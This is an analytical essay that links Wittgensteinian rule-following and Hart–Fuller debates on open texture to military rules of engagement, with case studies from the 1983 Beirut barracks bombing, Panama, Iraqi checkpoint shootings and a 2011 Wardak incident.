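Agreement may not be the test that people use. Boghossian, following McGinn, points out that a man who knew he was drunk would not require Jones to agree with him before crediting Jones with the concept of addition. He would care about agreement only while he was reliable at sums himself, and then the test is whether Jones gives the correct sum. Similarly, if an exhausted sergeant sees a recruit search a van that the sergeant would have waved through, he should ask what the order requires before he corrects the recruit. Kripke's answer also only describes how people in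 fact talk about meaning, and Boghossian does not see how such a description could prove that a language with a single speaker is impossible.

Wright argues that the community answer also undermines itself. Whether a statement is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. If there are no facts about meaning, there seem to be no facts about truth either, and the sceptic's own conclusion is not a fact. The sceptic could also ask which conditions anyone had attached to the sentence "Jones means addition", and Kripke's Wittgenstein would have no better reply than the woman had. Boghossian does not find it obvious that a denial of facts this sweeping is incoherent, but he sees a different contradiction. To say that some meaningful sentences cannot be true or false, one must treat truth as a real property, and the denial of facts about meaning implies that it is not one.

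The whole community can also be wrong. This objection applies most directly to a bolder theory, that to be correct is to agree with one's community. Wright defended this theory in 1980, writing that for the community itself "there is no authority, so no standard to meet", though he seems later to have given it up. Boghossian answers that if a horse-like cow can fool him on a dark night, it can fool 17,000 people just like him. The theory would then have to count their shared mistake as correct and hold that "horse" in their language means "horse or cow". A defender could say that agreement is the best substitute for truth that the sceptic has left us. Boghossian allows that agreement among people who have not colluded is usually some reason to accept a judgement, but he denies that it could fix what words mean, because people share too many mistakes.

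Kripke's version is more cautious. He does not claim to explain what following a rule consists in, so he need not say that the 17,000 are right. But this caution causes a problem at the checkpoint. Suppose that headlights set high on a vehicle make every sentry in the platoon overestimate its speed at dusk, so that they all mistake a slow tractor for a charging truck. They agree with one another, but anyone with a stopwatch could show that they are wrong. If disagreement with the others were the only ground for calling a sentry wrong, nobody in the platoon would have a ground for calling all of them wrong.

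An outsider could correct the platoon, which is one reason armies have inspectors and courts. But a wider community helps only if it does not share the mistake, and an outsider who relied on how many people agreed with him would be no better placed than the platoon. He would have to point to the tractor's speed and to the order.

### Meaning a case that one never thought of

Wright and Boghossian both think that the sceptic is unfair to demand that the woman work out what she meant from facts of some other kind. Wright imagines someone making the same demand about sight. A man says that he saw rain yesterday, but the sceptic lets him appeal only to damp ground, newspaper records and what he now seems to remember, not to his memory of seeing it. None of this would prove that he saw rain, and by the same reasoning nobody would ever have seen anything. The demand wrongly assumes that people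 must infer what they have seen. Wright thinks that people do not normally infer their own intentions either, so the woman may simply remember what she meant.

Intentions can also cover cases that nobody has considered. Wright's example is a landowner who intends to prosecute all trespassers. His intention applies to any number of people he has never thought about. Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher meant 1002 all along, even without thinking of it, and in remark 692 he accepts that anyone who gives a rule can mean it to cover a case they did not think of.

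Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" might be a basic state of mind, not made up of anything else. He called this idea "desperate" and found it mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that covers endless cases. Boghossian replies that this only restates the puzzle and gives no reason to think that there are no such states. He concedes that treating meaning as basic has its own difficulties, including how people know the contents of their own thoughts. Wright concedes that the ordinary notion of intention might turn out to be incoherent, but sees nothing in the sceptic's argument to show that it is.

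On this view, the lieutenant who ordered his platoon to search every vehicle might truthfully say that he meant horse carts too, although he had not thought of them. The sentry who waved one through would then have misapplied the order. But Wright says that an intention settles whether an action fulfils it "when it is determinate", and the lieutenant's intention may not have been determinate about the driverless truck. Finding out how often officers' intentions leave a case undecided would take evidence about particular officers and their orders.

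### Predicting an application and calling it correct

Someone who had read the log and watched the platoon for a week might predict that it would search the first ambulance. If the soldiers searched it, the prediction would be right, whatever the order required. If they waved it through, the observer would have to revise the description of the platoon. But when soldiers fail to do what an order requires, they have made a mistake, and nobody rewrites the order to match what they did.

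The difference is easy to miss because good soldiers mostly do what they should, so a prediction of what they will do usually matches a judgment of what they should do. Even someone who could predict everything the platoon would do would predict its lapses at four in the morning along with its proper searches, and would need to know what the order required to tell which were the lapses. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw a similar distinction for language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, where the models' finite training data take the place of the woman's past sums.

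## Whether better drafting can settle unforeseen cases

To tell a platoon's lapses from its proper searches, an observer has to know what the order required, and the obvious place to look is its wording. If drafters could write an order that settled what to do with every vehicle, including those they had never imagined, nobody would need to ask what the lieutenant had meant or what his soldiers usually did. How close drafters can come to this depends on how the order fails in a new case, and it can fail in three different ways.

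A rule's words may not clearly apply to an unforeseen case. Suppose sentries may fire on anyone who points a weapon at them. A man beyond the wire is holding the controller of a small drone, which is hovering over the post with a grenade slung underneath. A sentry who sees all this clearly may still wonder whether the man is pointing a weapon at him.

A soldier may understand an order but be unsure of the facts. At dusk, a sentry sees a figure on a roof raise something long to his shoulder, which could be a rifle or a piece of pipe. The sentry knows what the order means in either case, but he needs better light to tell which it is.

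Obeying an order may also defeat its purpose, even when the words and the facts are both clear. A commander wants to keep villagers away from the fighting at night, so he orders his sentries to turn back everyone who comes up the road. One night shells land on the village, and its people run up the road to escape. If the sentries obey, they send the villagers back into the danger the commander wanted to spare them.

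A definition of "weapon" would deal with the drone. No definition would help with the figure on the roof, because the sentry cannot see it clearly. Drafters can only decide beforehand what he should do while he is unsure, and they have every reason to, since poor light is easy to foresee in war. For the villagers, drafters would have to either write an exception, which they could do only if they had foreseen the shelling, or let sentries depart from the order.

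### Open texture and vagueness

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that nobody can completely define an ordinary word for things in the world. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton 2023) explains that Waismann introduced this idea, known as open texture, to refute that doctrine. Someone who says that there is a cat next door can look at the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. But the animal might later grow to a gigantic size, or come back to life after dying. The speaker would then have to choose between calling it a new species and calling it a cat with extraordinary properties, and past use of the word "cat" would not settle the choice.

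Open texture differs from vagueness. An order to fire on vehicles that approach "at high speed" is vague because sentries already disagree about whether fifty kilometres an hour counts, and drafters can fix this by specifying a speed. "Driver" was not vague in this way while every car had somebody at the wheel. The driverless taxi made it unclear, but the word had an open texture even before anyone built such a taxi, because somebody could have. Waismann, quoted by Thornton, described open texture as "something like *possibility of vagueness*". Drafters who hear about the taxi can add that a remote operator counts as a driver, but such additions cover only the possibilities they have thought of.

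For this reason, Margalit writes in *Open Texture* that no set of rules can determine how such words apply in all possible situations. Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, goes further and places the difficulty in the concepts themselves as well as in people's limited foresight. On that view, even a perfect forecast of the coming year would give drafters a definition good enough for that year, but not a complete one. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not properly separate what words mean from what people can know, and that he seems to have thought only definitions can draw a boundary. If examples or shared habits can also draw one, an incomplete definition may leave less open than he supposed.

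A drafter might reply that he need not plan for cases as unlikely as a gigantic cat. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes a passage in which Waismann allows that the overlooked possibility may be very faint, and an order for one checkpoint only has to last a few months. This is a good reply for a park-keeper but a weaker one in war, because an enemy can study how sentries behave and look for an approach that their orders do not cover.

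### The ban on vehicles in the park

Lawyers usually discuss the limits of drafting through an example from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is not obvious. Hart concluded that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate at all, and that a penumbra of debatable cases surrounds the core.

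Deduction cannot settle the debatable cases. If no vehicles may enter and this thing is a vehicle, it follows that it may not enter, but somebody has to decide that it is a vehicle. "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars," Hart wrote, and in the penumbra of debatable cases someone must take responsibility for deciding. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart was answering the American legal realists, who he thought underestimated how often the law is clear because they studied too many difficult appeals. The core of clear cases therefore mattered to him as much as the penumbra did.

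Hart also described a bad way of handling the penumbra, in which a judge takes the features of a standard car (it runs on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power) and treats them as the whole meaning of "vehicle" whatever the consequences. The judge would then have to ban electric toy cars and allow bicycles. The officer who told his sentries that a driver continues to approach "unless he brakes at once" made a similar mistake. Hart thought a sensible decision in the penumbra is made with some aim in mind, so somebody deciding whether a drone controller counts as a weapon would have to consider what the order is for.

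The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that people rely on a rule's purpose even in clear cases. They know that a noisy car must stay out of the park because it would go against any likely purpose of the rule, whether that is quiet or the safety of people walking. He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. Anyone would call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller did not think this settled whether the rule excluded it.

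His other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could free the passenger and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law.

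This approach suits unforeseen cases better than asking what the drafters had in mind, since they had nothing in mind about a case they never imagined. Schauer points out that the purpose a reasonable person might see in a reasonable law, which is roughly what Fuller sought, can be very different from the mental states of the people who wrote it. The sentries on the village road could reason, without calling anyone, that the commander closed the road to protect the villagers and that they should therefore let the villagers through.

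Knowing an order's purpose helps less when the order has two. If the commander also closed the road to stop enemy fighters from slipping past among the villagers, the purposes conflict, and the sentries have to decide which matters more. He could rank both purposes on the card, but the sentries would then have to apply the ranking too, and the regress would begin again.

Fuller also valued the lawyer's habit of inventing borderline cases, because it helps people understand a rule and may make its aim clearer. Officers can do this before they issue an order. Testing a draft against cases involving a drone, an ambulance and a crowd of refugees would expose many faults in an afternoon, but not those that appear only in cases nobody thought of.

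In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart borrowed Waismann's phrase "open texture" and applied it to law. Thornton argues that the two men were describing different things. Waismann was writing about concepts and whether people can fully verify statements that use them, while Hart's idea is closer to ordinary vagueness in the law. Thornton blames part of the confusion on the English translation, which dropped half of the German phrase *Porosität der Begriffe*, "the porosity of concepts". Drafters could choose to reduce much of what Hart called open texture by writing more precisely, but they cannot eliminate the possibility of cases like Waismann's gigantic cat.

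### Following a rule to a poor result

Schauer thinks the deeper disagreement between Hart and Fuller was about formality, or how far officials should keep to the words of a rule when they conflict with its purpose. In an earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he made the case for keeping to the words. A restaurant owner bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban also excludes a quiet dog that would annoy nobody, and it doesn't cover other nuisances. If the doorman judged each dog by whether it would annoy anyone, the ban would make no difference, because he would be acting directly on the owner's reason for it. A rule settles cases only if people follow it even when it gives a poor result.

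A commander may want his sentries, who are often tired and frightened, to follow a rule even when their own judgement goes against it. If a sentry's judgement would go wrong twelve times in a thousand encounters, and a crude rule such as "never fire on a vehicle that has stopped" would go wrong eight times, the commander should prefer the rule. He should prefer it even knowing that in some of the eight cases the sentry could have done better by breaking it. A sentry who is sure he has met one of those cases has a reason to break the rule. But sentries who are mistaken feel just as sure, so the commander still has a reason to want all of them to obey. Schauer recognised this conflict between the rule-maker and the person under the rule, and did not think argument could remove it.

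The argument depends on how often each kind of case comes up, which makes it weak for unforeseen cases. The commander can compare the two error rates for lost commuters and ordinary bombers because he has met both. He has no error rates for something nobody has imagined, and a rule that did well with commuters may do very badly with it. A policy of keeping to the words also does not help a sentry who doubts whether they apply. Even if he resolves to follow the order whatever the result, he still has to work out whether the man with the drone controller is pointing a weapon.

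### Whether Wittgenstein shows that law is indeterminate

According to *On the Application of Wittgenstein’s Later Ideas in Modern Legal Theory*, opponents of legal formalism argued that law is "radically indeterminate" because language is. If they were right, a carefully drafted order would settle no more unforeseen cases than a careless one.

*Wittgenstein and Legal Realism* (1998) reports replies by Brian Langille, Gene Smith and Andrei Marmor, who hold that Wittgenstein was showing that people who think language is indeterminate misunderstand how it works. This agrees with remark 201, where Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. Brian Bix, a legal philosopher at the University of Minnesota, argued sharply that Wittgenstein's ideas have no direct bearing on jurisprudence, including this problem. Wittgenstein's own examples support Bix. Everybody agrees how to continue his number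 series after 1000, and he was asking what makes that answer right, whereas lawyers need help with cases in which people disagree about the answer.

Bix also suggests that the two sides may disagree because they do not share a way of life, or because the disputed words are used to judge conduct instead of describing it. Rules of engagement contain many such words. Two lieutenants can agree on the facts of a shooting and use the word "necessary" in the same way, and still disagree about whether the force was necessary, because one would accept more risk to his own men to spare a stranger. A longer definition will not resolve their disagreement, though a commander can choose between their views.

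*Breaking the Rules*, the article that reports these replies, accepts that Wittgenstein was not arguing that language is indeterminate, but suggests that his case against explaining meaning by rules may still undermine the determinacy of legal rules. It looks for the source of correct legal answers in the characteristics of legal practice. If that is right, careful drafting works because lawyers and soldiers share ways of reading orders, and it should work worst in cases for which they have not yet developed any.

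### A rule for everything else

Drafters can provide for cases they have not imagined by listing the conditions under which soldiers may fire and adding a closure rule, such as "if no listed condition is met, hold fire". The order then covers every case, even if the list has gaps.

The closure rule does not help a sentry decide whether a listed condition is met. Suppose the only condition is that the driver threatens an attack. The sentry can conclude that the closure rule applies to the slowing car only after deciding that its driver is not threatening an attack, which is what he was unsure about. The driver is either threatening an attack or not, and the order has a result either way, but the sentry cannot work out by logic alone which is the case.

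A better closure rule would also cover doubt: "if in doubt whether a condition is met, hold fire". This would settle many more cases, because two sentries who disagree about whether the car is a threat may well agree that it is doubtful. It would also settle the case of the figure on the roof. But a sentry is seldom free of all doubt, so he would hardly ever fire if the slightest doubt counted. If only serious doubt counted, he would have to judge how serious his doubt was.

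A closure rule determines who suffers from mistakes, but does not make them rarer in general. "Hold fire" protects the driver and puts the risk on the sentry, while "fire on anything that crosses the line" does the reverse. Drafters have to choose between these for situations they cannot foresee. They can eliminate unclear words and unclear facts, but only by accepting that some clear results will defeat the purpose of the order.

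### Beirut, October 1983

American marines landed in Beirut in September 1982 as part of a multinational force meant to support the Lebanese government mainly through its visible presence. The DOD Commission (1983), which investigated the bombing of their barracks a year later, described the rules they had been given. They could use force only in self-defence or to defend Lebanese units operating with them. The rules defined a hostile act as an attack by releasing, launching or firing a weapon. Guidance from Washington had also mentioned a "hostile threat", which nobody had defined. Marines were to warn intruders who crossed their lines and, if the intruders stayed, report this and ask for instructions. They could use force against an intruder only if he committed a hostile act. This worked much like a closure rule in favour of holding fire, except that commanders could use necessary force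 to protect their troops when there was no time to ask.

On 18 April 1983 a bomb destroyed the American embassy in Beirut. Marines began guarding the buildings the embassy staff had moved to, and on 1 May their commander asked for rules to deal with attacks by vehicles and people on foot. A week later, the headquarters of American forces in Europe extended the definition of a hostile act to include attempts to breach barriers or roadblocks, but only for the embassy guards, who carried these rules on a Blue Card. The marines at the airport carried a White Card, which did not mention breached barriers. It required them to call on local forces for help in all self-defence efforts, and to return fire only at a distinct target. According to the official Marine Corps history, *US Marines In Lebanon 1982-1984*, instructors drilled marines in the rules repeatedly and held "what if" sessions on contingencies.

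Someone in the chain of command had therefore foreseen an attack by truck, since the marines at the embassy had a written rule about it. The airport force also received many warnings about car bombs, though few details of how an attack might come. But the instructions to sentries guarding the headquarters there covered moving vehicles only at the gates, where marines searched them or let them in, and did not cover a truck that drove through the perimeter.

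These sentries also had contradictory orders about loading their rifles. The White Card required a loaded magazine in the weapon. But the marine commander had ordered the sentries on several posts inside the compound to keep their magazines out of their rifles, because he feared that an accidental shot might injure a civilian. This restriction worried every marine the DOD Commission interviewed.

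At about 6.22 on the morning of Sunday 23 October, a large yellow Mercedes truck accelerated through a car park, turned, flattened the barbed wire and drove between two of these posts. It went through an open gate, crushed the sergeant of the guard's booth and stopped in the lobby of the headquarters building. A second or two later, it exploded with the force of more than 12,000 pounds of TNT, killing 241 Americans. The sentry on Post 7 had heard the truck cross the wire and suspected at once that it was a bomb. He inserted a magazine, chambered a round and took aim, but by then the truck was inside the building.

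Martins describes the sentries' response as tentative, but the man on Post 7 seems to have lost time loading his weapon, not deciding what to do. Other marines also recognised the threat. According to *The Making of a Tragedy* (2023), Lance Corporal Eddie DiFranco later remembered that as soon as he saw the truck, he "knew what was going to happen". People often remember being surer than they were, but the conduct of the sentry on Post 7 supports his account. The wording of the rule and the facts were clear enough. The truck had not released, launched or fired anything when it crossed the wire, so on a literal reading of a rule meant to protect the force, it had committed no hostile act, and the sentries had no authority to shoot until it was too late.

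The 241 deaths cannot all be attributed to the rules. Even at thirty-five miles an hour, the lowest speed witnesses reported, the truck would have covered the 330 feet from the roadway to the building in under seven seconds, and rifle fire might not have stopped it. The DOD Commission thought the bomb would probably have caused major damage and significant casualties even if it had gone off in the roadway. It also blamed the battalion commander for housing about 350 people in one building. It could not determine whether full compliance with the prescribed alert procedures would have prevented the disaster, but it did not dismiss the possibility.

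The DOD Commission still found fault with the drafting. In its *Conclusions and Recommendations*, it said that nobody had given the marine commander a single set of rules with specific guidance against this type of attack. It also found that the mission statement, the original rules and the two cards had together contributed to a "mind-set" that made the marines less ready for it. The commission held that effective rules must define hostile intent and hostile action to match the conditions in which soldiers will apply them, and must give the commander explicit authority to respond quickly. It thought the embassy rules should have covered every marine in Beirut.

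Senior headquarters did not agree that the marines had lacked authority. Late on the day of the bombing, the naval commander off Beirut asked for permission to fire on any civilian vehicle that approached marine positions at high speed and failed to acknowledge signals to stop. The European headquarters answered that the existing rules on self-protection allowed this. The Sixth Fleet made a similar request in November and received the same answer, but this time headquarters promised to include specific rules in its next revision.

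The generals in Europe and the marines at the airport had thus read the same text differently for a year. Fuller's method would not have settled which reading was right, because headquarters could appeal to the purpose of protecting the force, and the marine commander to the purpose of keeping it neutral, for which he thought strict restraint essential. His reading was reasonable for a force whose mission was to be a peaceful presence, and he had some evidence for it. The embassy guards had needed a new rule, which was hard to explain if the original rules already covered trucks that broke through barriers. Headquarters replied that guarding the embassy went beyond the force's self-defence, but the marines at the airport could not have learned this from their card.

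The longer text did settle the matter. After the bombing, all the marines received rules similar to those of the embassy guards, which let them fire on a truck that broke through the wire without waiting for an explosion. They no longer had to decide whether a truck can be a weapon that someone "releases". But the drafters had added a case that had already happened twice, and their success does not suggest that they could have provided for one that had never happened. The wording the naval commander had asked for also left the sentries to judge what counted as high speed and whether a driver had acknowledged a signal. About 3,000 vehicles a day used the roads in and around the airport, and a driver in a hurry who misunderstood a marine's gesture now risked being shot.

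## Hostile intent: a term tested on hard cases

The commission that investigated the Beirut bombing wanted rules that defined hostile intent for the conditions in which soldiers would have to recognise it. Hostile intent is harder to define than a hostile act because a soldier has to recognise it from the outside, usually in a stranger, before anybody has fired.

### The American definitions

The exact definitions in the American peacetime rules were classified in 1994, but Martins summarized hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force". The standing rules of 2005 keep this core and extend it to threats against designated people and property, and to threats of force that would obstruct the mission.

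The 1-69 Infantry, an American battalion in Baghdad whose soldiers shot dead the Italian intelligence officer Nicola Calipari in March 2005, had a fuller definition of hostile intent. *Verbale Calipari* (2005), an online copy of the American army's report on the shooting, reproduces it. The threatened force had to be likely to cause death, serious permanent injury or significant damage to property. Soldiers could judge hostile intent by whether a "threatening force or individual" had the "capability and preparedness" to do such harm. They could also rely on other evidence, above all intelligence reports, if it pointed clearly to a surprise attack that was about to happen.

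Neither definition mentions what the person wants. Martins explains that rules might treat a foreign soldier who aims a machine gun from a prepared position as clearly demonstrating hostile intent, whether or not he means to harm anyone. The sentry then does not have to judge what the soldier is thinking. "Hostile intent" becomes more a label for conduct that looks dangerous enough than a description of someone's thoughts, and it is hard to specify which conduct qualifies.

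The word "threat" adds to the difficulty because it has two meanings. It can mean an expression of intent to harm, such as a shaken fist, even from someone who would never strike, or it can mean a source of danger, such as a lorry with failed brakes. A sentry who asks whether a driver is *making* a threat will look for signs of hostility, while one who asks whether the driver *is* a threat will look at speed and distance. The two sentries can agree on all the facts about a car and still disagree about whether there is a threat.

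### Imminence, capability and preparedness

Lawyers discussing imminence still quote US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 about an attack on the steamship *Caroline*. He allowed self-defence only where the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". On this test a sentry could not shoot a driver eighty metres away, because the sentry still has time to wave, shout or step behind a wall. Under the looser standing rules of 2005, imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous, so a sentry could act earlier, but the rules do not specify how much earlier.

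Corn blames part of this looseness on the history of the rules. Their self-defence provisions began as Cold War guidance for the navy and treat the defence of a soldier, a unit and the nation within one framework. As the American government took a broader view of when a state may strike first, the rules for individual soldiers broadened too. Corn thinks this is a legal mistake. An attack on a warship may well be an attack on the United States, but a platoon that drives bandits away from a food-distribution point is not exercising national self-defence.

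The circumstances also differ. Martins describes a navy captain with a military lawyer beside him on the bridge while a Soviet ship closes in, whereas land units below brigade level had no lawyer readily available. He also quotes a commentator who doubted the contrast was so sharp, because frigate captains often operate alone and have to decide quickly.

The capability test excludes hardly anyone at a checkpoint, because any driver can run a sentry over and the sentry cannot see a bomb in the boot. Preparedness is more informative when it is visible, as when a crew mans a loaded gun. But an allied policeman with a loaded rifle on the next corner is also capable of inflicting damage and prepared to do so. The battalion's wording excludes him only because it refers to a *threatening* force or individual, and the sentry needed the definition to work out who is threatening.

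The clause about intelligence has a similar gap. Suppose headquarters reports that bombers are using white taxis. The report is about white taxis in general, and in a large city nearly all of them will be carrying ordinary passengers. Whether it "clearly" indicates that an approaching taxi is about to attack depends on how many white taxis there are, how good the source is and what else the sentry can see.

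### Four wordings of one rule

Each American unit used to write its own version of the rule on self-defence for operations short of war. Martins sets out the versions of four infantry units, all written within a few years of one another. The table compares how they treat a man who aims a rifle at a soldier but has not yet fired.

| Unit | Provision for an attack not yet made | The aimed rifle |
|---|---|---|
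| 10th Mountain Division, 1993 | "a clear demonstration of hostile intent in your presence" | The soldier may fire if aiming is a clear demonstration |
| 25th Infantry Division, 1991 | "a clearly imminent attack" | The soldier is to defend himself if the attack is clearly imminent |
| 75th Ranger Regiment, 1992 | None, beyond the statement that the right of self-defence is never denied | The text mentions returning fire only |
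| 82nd Airborne Division, 1989 | "threats of imminent attack", which count as hostile acts | The soldier may fire if aiming is such a threat |

Martins finds nothing inherently wrong with any of these, but he objects that soldiers in the same army learned different texts, which made the rules harder to interpret and prevented standard training. The Rangers' drafter left hostile intent out, the 25th Division's drafter only implied it, and the 82nd Airborne's drafter folded it into the definition of a hostile act. That last choice also conflicted with the higher-level rules, which kept the two terms separate.

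The texts also differ on what must be clear, which would matter at a barrier. The 10th Mountain Division requires the *demonstration* to be clear, while the 25th Division requires the *imminence* to be clear. A man who screams that he will come back tomorrow with a bomb has clearly demonstrated hostile intent, but no attack is imminent. The 82nd Airborne's text does not use the word "clear", so its soldiers could conclude that they need less certainty.

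Under the 25th Division's rules, soldiers "will" defend themselves, which reads as a duty, whereas the Rangers "may" return fire. Only the 10th Mountain Division's rules also authorise deadly force when armed groups, mobs or rioters threaten human life. That clause would seem to apply if a crowd were about to kill a shopkeeper while ignoring the soldiers, although the drafters placed it under the heading of self-defence. The Rangers' rules cover only the soldier, his unit and the people accompanying them.

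An army can remove these differences by issuing one text, and the 2005 rules largely do this at the top of the chain of command. A single text would make soldiers' answers more uniform, but they would still have to judge for themselves whether an aimed rifle is a threat of imminent attack, which three of the four texts do not specify.

### Questions from Panama

American soldiers put that question to their officers in Panama. Between 1987 and 1990 they served there alongside the Panamanian Defence Forces, which answered to the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega. The Americans had trained mainly to shoot identified enemies on sight, but now had orders to avoid open provocation. Martins calls the questions they asked about hostile intent sensible. They wanted to know:

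- whether coming under fire was the only clear sign of hostile intent
- whether a Panamanian soldier showed it by aiming a rifle at them
- whether he still did if many Panamanian soldiers had aimed before without firing

Under the definition, some conduct short of shooting must count as demonstrating hostile intent, since otherwise the term would add nothing to "hostile act". Aiming a rifle is one of the strongest candidates, and Martins's example of the machine gunner suggests that the drafters would have included it.

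The question about earlier aiming is harder. Suppose Panamanian soldiers had aimed at Americans forty times and never fired. One could say that aiming was a customary insult there and had never demonstrated hostile intent, or that it had demonstrated hostile intent each time and the Americans had been lucky or patient. Both descriptions fit all forty incidents, but they imply different answers about whether an American soldier may shoot the forty-first time.

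The two senses of "threat" also lead to different conclusions here. If it means danger, every harmless incident is some reason to think the next one less dangerous. If it means a menacing act, the forty-first man is making a threat just as the first one did. And an enemy who knew that the Americans had learned to ignore aimed rifles could begin a real attack by aiming one. A record of harmless incidents is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be for brakes or the weather, which do not adapt to what sentries expect.

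A commander could settle whether aiming a weapon shows hostile intent by ordering his soldiers to treat it that way always or never. Either order would be clear, but the first could start a war over an insult and the second could get a soldier killed. Choosing between them is a policy decision, which he cannot make just by studying the word "intent" more closely.

After the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, one rifle company was sent to restore order along the western edge of the city of Colón. Its orders did not use the term "hostile intent" and began with "Shoot all armed civilians". A soldier can usually see whether a civilian is armed, but the order covered a man guarding his own shop with a shotgun as well as a sniper. Martins reports that the soldiers apparently killed no one who was carrying a weapon for self-protection, so either they met no such person or they did not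 apply the order as written.

### What soldiers took for hostile intent in Iraq

In *Dangerous feelings*, Gregory (2019) examined how soldiers used the term "hostile intent" by reviewing 154 declassified incident reports, which the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Investigating officers found that the soldiers had acted within the rules of engagement in 119 of the reports (77%) and had violated them in five. The findings were missing or redacted in another 16, and Gregory's summary does not include the findings of the remaining 14.

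Gregory writes that coalition checkpoints in Iraq were at one point killing or wounding an average of one civilian a day. Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* dates this to 2006 and 2007. Its opening talking points give the figure as one civilian *killed* a day, but its summary uses "killed or injured", which agrees with Gregory. The difference is large, since many shootings wound more people than they kill.

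The individual cases are worse than the totals suggest. Soldiers shot a man who was wandering in the road with a potato in his hand, which they mistook for a grenade. They killed a three-year-old boy because the taxi he was in was going unusually fast. They pursued and shot a driver who had made a "suspicious U-turn" on his way to a checkpoint. Another man died after falling asleep in his rubbish truck at the side of the road. Other reports mention drivers who drifted into the wrong lane, and people who avoided eye contact, walked erratically or became agitated when soldiers stopped them.

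Most of this conduct is ambiguous. A bomber might drive fast and avoid a soldier's eye, but so might a man who is late and frightened of soldiers. The potato case is a factual mistake that better light or binoculars might have prevented. But a driver who makes a U-turn away from a barrier is moving away from the people he is supposedly about to attack, and it is hard to see how an attack could be imminent on any reading of the word. The soldiers may have thought he was fetching others or had something to hide, but neither would be a threat of imminent force.

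The idea that avoiding soldiers is itself hostile has a long history. In 1968 an American brigade in Vietnam allowed its soldiers to fire on armed enemy personnel who showed hostile intent by shooting, by occupying a firing position or by "taking evasive action". Martins remarks that this somewhat begs the question of who the enemy is. Once a soldier has decided that a man is an enemy, the man's running away looks like enemy conduct, although a civilian would also run.

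The reports do not show how often soldiers judge hostile intent correctly, because they cover only incidents that the army recorded, investigated and later released. They leave out drivers whom soldiers stopped without firing, so they can't be used to calculate what proportion of agitated drivers were bombers. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, said that his forces there had shot "an amazing number of people" and that none had proved to be a real threat.

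Critics usually blame vague rules for such deaths. Gregory has some sympathy with this explanation but thinks it assumes too much conscious reasoning. He describes the decisions as *affective judgements*, in which a feeling of danger comes before any deliberate application of a rule. He also claims that assumptions about race and gender shape this feeling, so soldiers see certain people, above all Middle Eastern men of military age, as dangerous before those people have done anything.

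There is fairly good evidence that feeling plays a part in soldiers' judgments of hostile intent. According to Peace Science Digest, soldiers wrote about bad feelings, gut instincts and a tense atmosphere even when investigators had asked only for the facts. But feelings can come from training and experience as well as from prejudice. An experienced sentry's unease about a car may be his way of noticing that it sits too low on its springs. If trained people normally apply rules without first reasoning about them, as Wittgenstein held, then having such a feeling does not show that a soldier has stopped following the rule.

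The claim about race is harder to establish from these reports. Almost everyone who approached a checkpoint in Iraq was Iraqi, so the reports rarely show how soldiers treated people who behaved alike but looked different. An experiment could vary a driver's appearance and keep his conduct the same. Gregory also found that soldiers were more likely to see military-age men as a threat where there had been earlier attacks. Soldiers may have used those attacks to justify a prejudice, or they may have been responding to them reasonably. Even if most attackers were young men, that would give soldiers a reason to watch young men closely, but it would not make a U-turn an attack.

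Peace Science Digest's summary of the study proposes changing soldiers' assumptions instead of tightening the rules, but its practical advice says that tighter rules would probably reduce the killings. The cases support the second view at least in part. A rule that a vehicle turning away does not show hostile intent would have forbidden the soldiers to shoot the driver who made the U-turn, whatever they felt about him, though no comparable rule would have helped in the case of the potato.

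### A doctor in Wardak

On 21 July 2011 a bomb exploded under an American patrol in Wardak province, Afghanistan. *The Law of War* (Gualdoni, 2012) recounts that the blast threw a 45,000-pound armoured vehicle ten feet into the air and wounded the five soldiers inside. Gunmen fired from the hillsides, and two white cars sped away, their occupants shooting. The soldiers followed the bomb's detonation wire across an open field towards a black car, which was parked near other cars whose occupants were waiting for the shooting to stop.

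As three soldiers approached, a figure in bulky black clothing got out and moved towards the boot, which seemed to have a wire trailing from it. Sergeant First Class Walter Taylor and Sergeant Nicholas Wilson thought the person was about to fetch a weapon or set off a bomb, and both fired. They killed Dr Aqila Hikmat. Two other people from the car died, and another was wounded. The army charged Taylor with negligent homicide. Its rules in Afghanistan required him to positively identify a suspected threat as hostile before using deadly force.

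Given what the soldiers believed, the situation met every part of the battalion definition of hostile intent used in Baghdad. A car bomb could have killed them, the wire suggested preparation, and a person reaching for the boot might have been a second or two from detonating it. If there had been a bomb, hardly anyone would have disputed that the person showed hostile intent.

The doubt was mainly about the facts, and about how much evidence a soldier needs before he may treat a belief as certain enough. The detonating wire and the trailing wire were evidence of an attack. The other cars were evidence against one, since the people around this car had stopped for an innocent reason. The phrase "capability and preparedness" gives a soldier no method for weighing this evidence, and "reasonable certainty" only requires him to weigh it. The people who remained in the car raise a separate problem,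 because self-defence depends on conduct, and the two sergeants were alarmed by the conduct of the person walking to the boot.

Gualdoni thinks such prosecutions punish soldiers for snap decisions made under vague and conflicting guidance. He would require malice, or some other guilty state of mind, in place of what he regards as mere negligence. This would protect a soldier who made an honest mistake, but whether he deserves punishment is a separate question from the one in the rule, which is whether the person he killed showed hostile intent, or whether he had enough reason to think she did.

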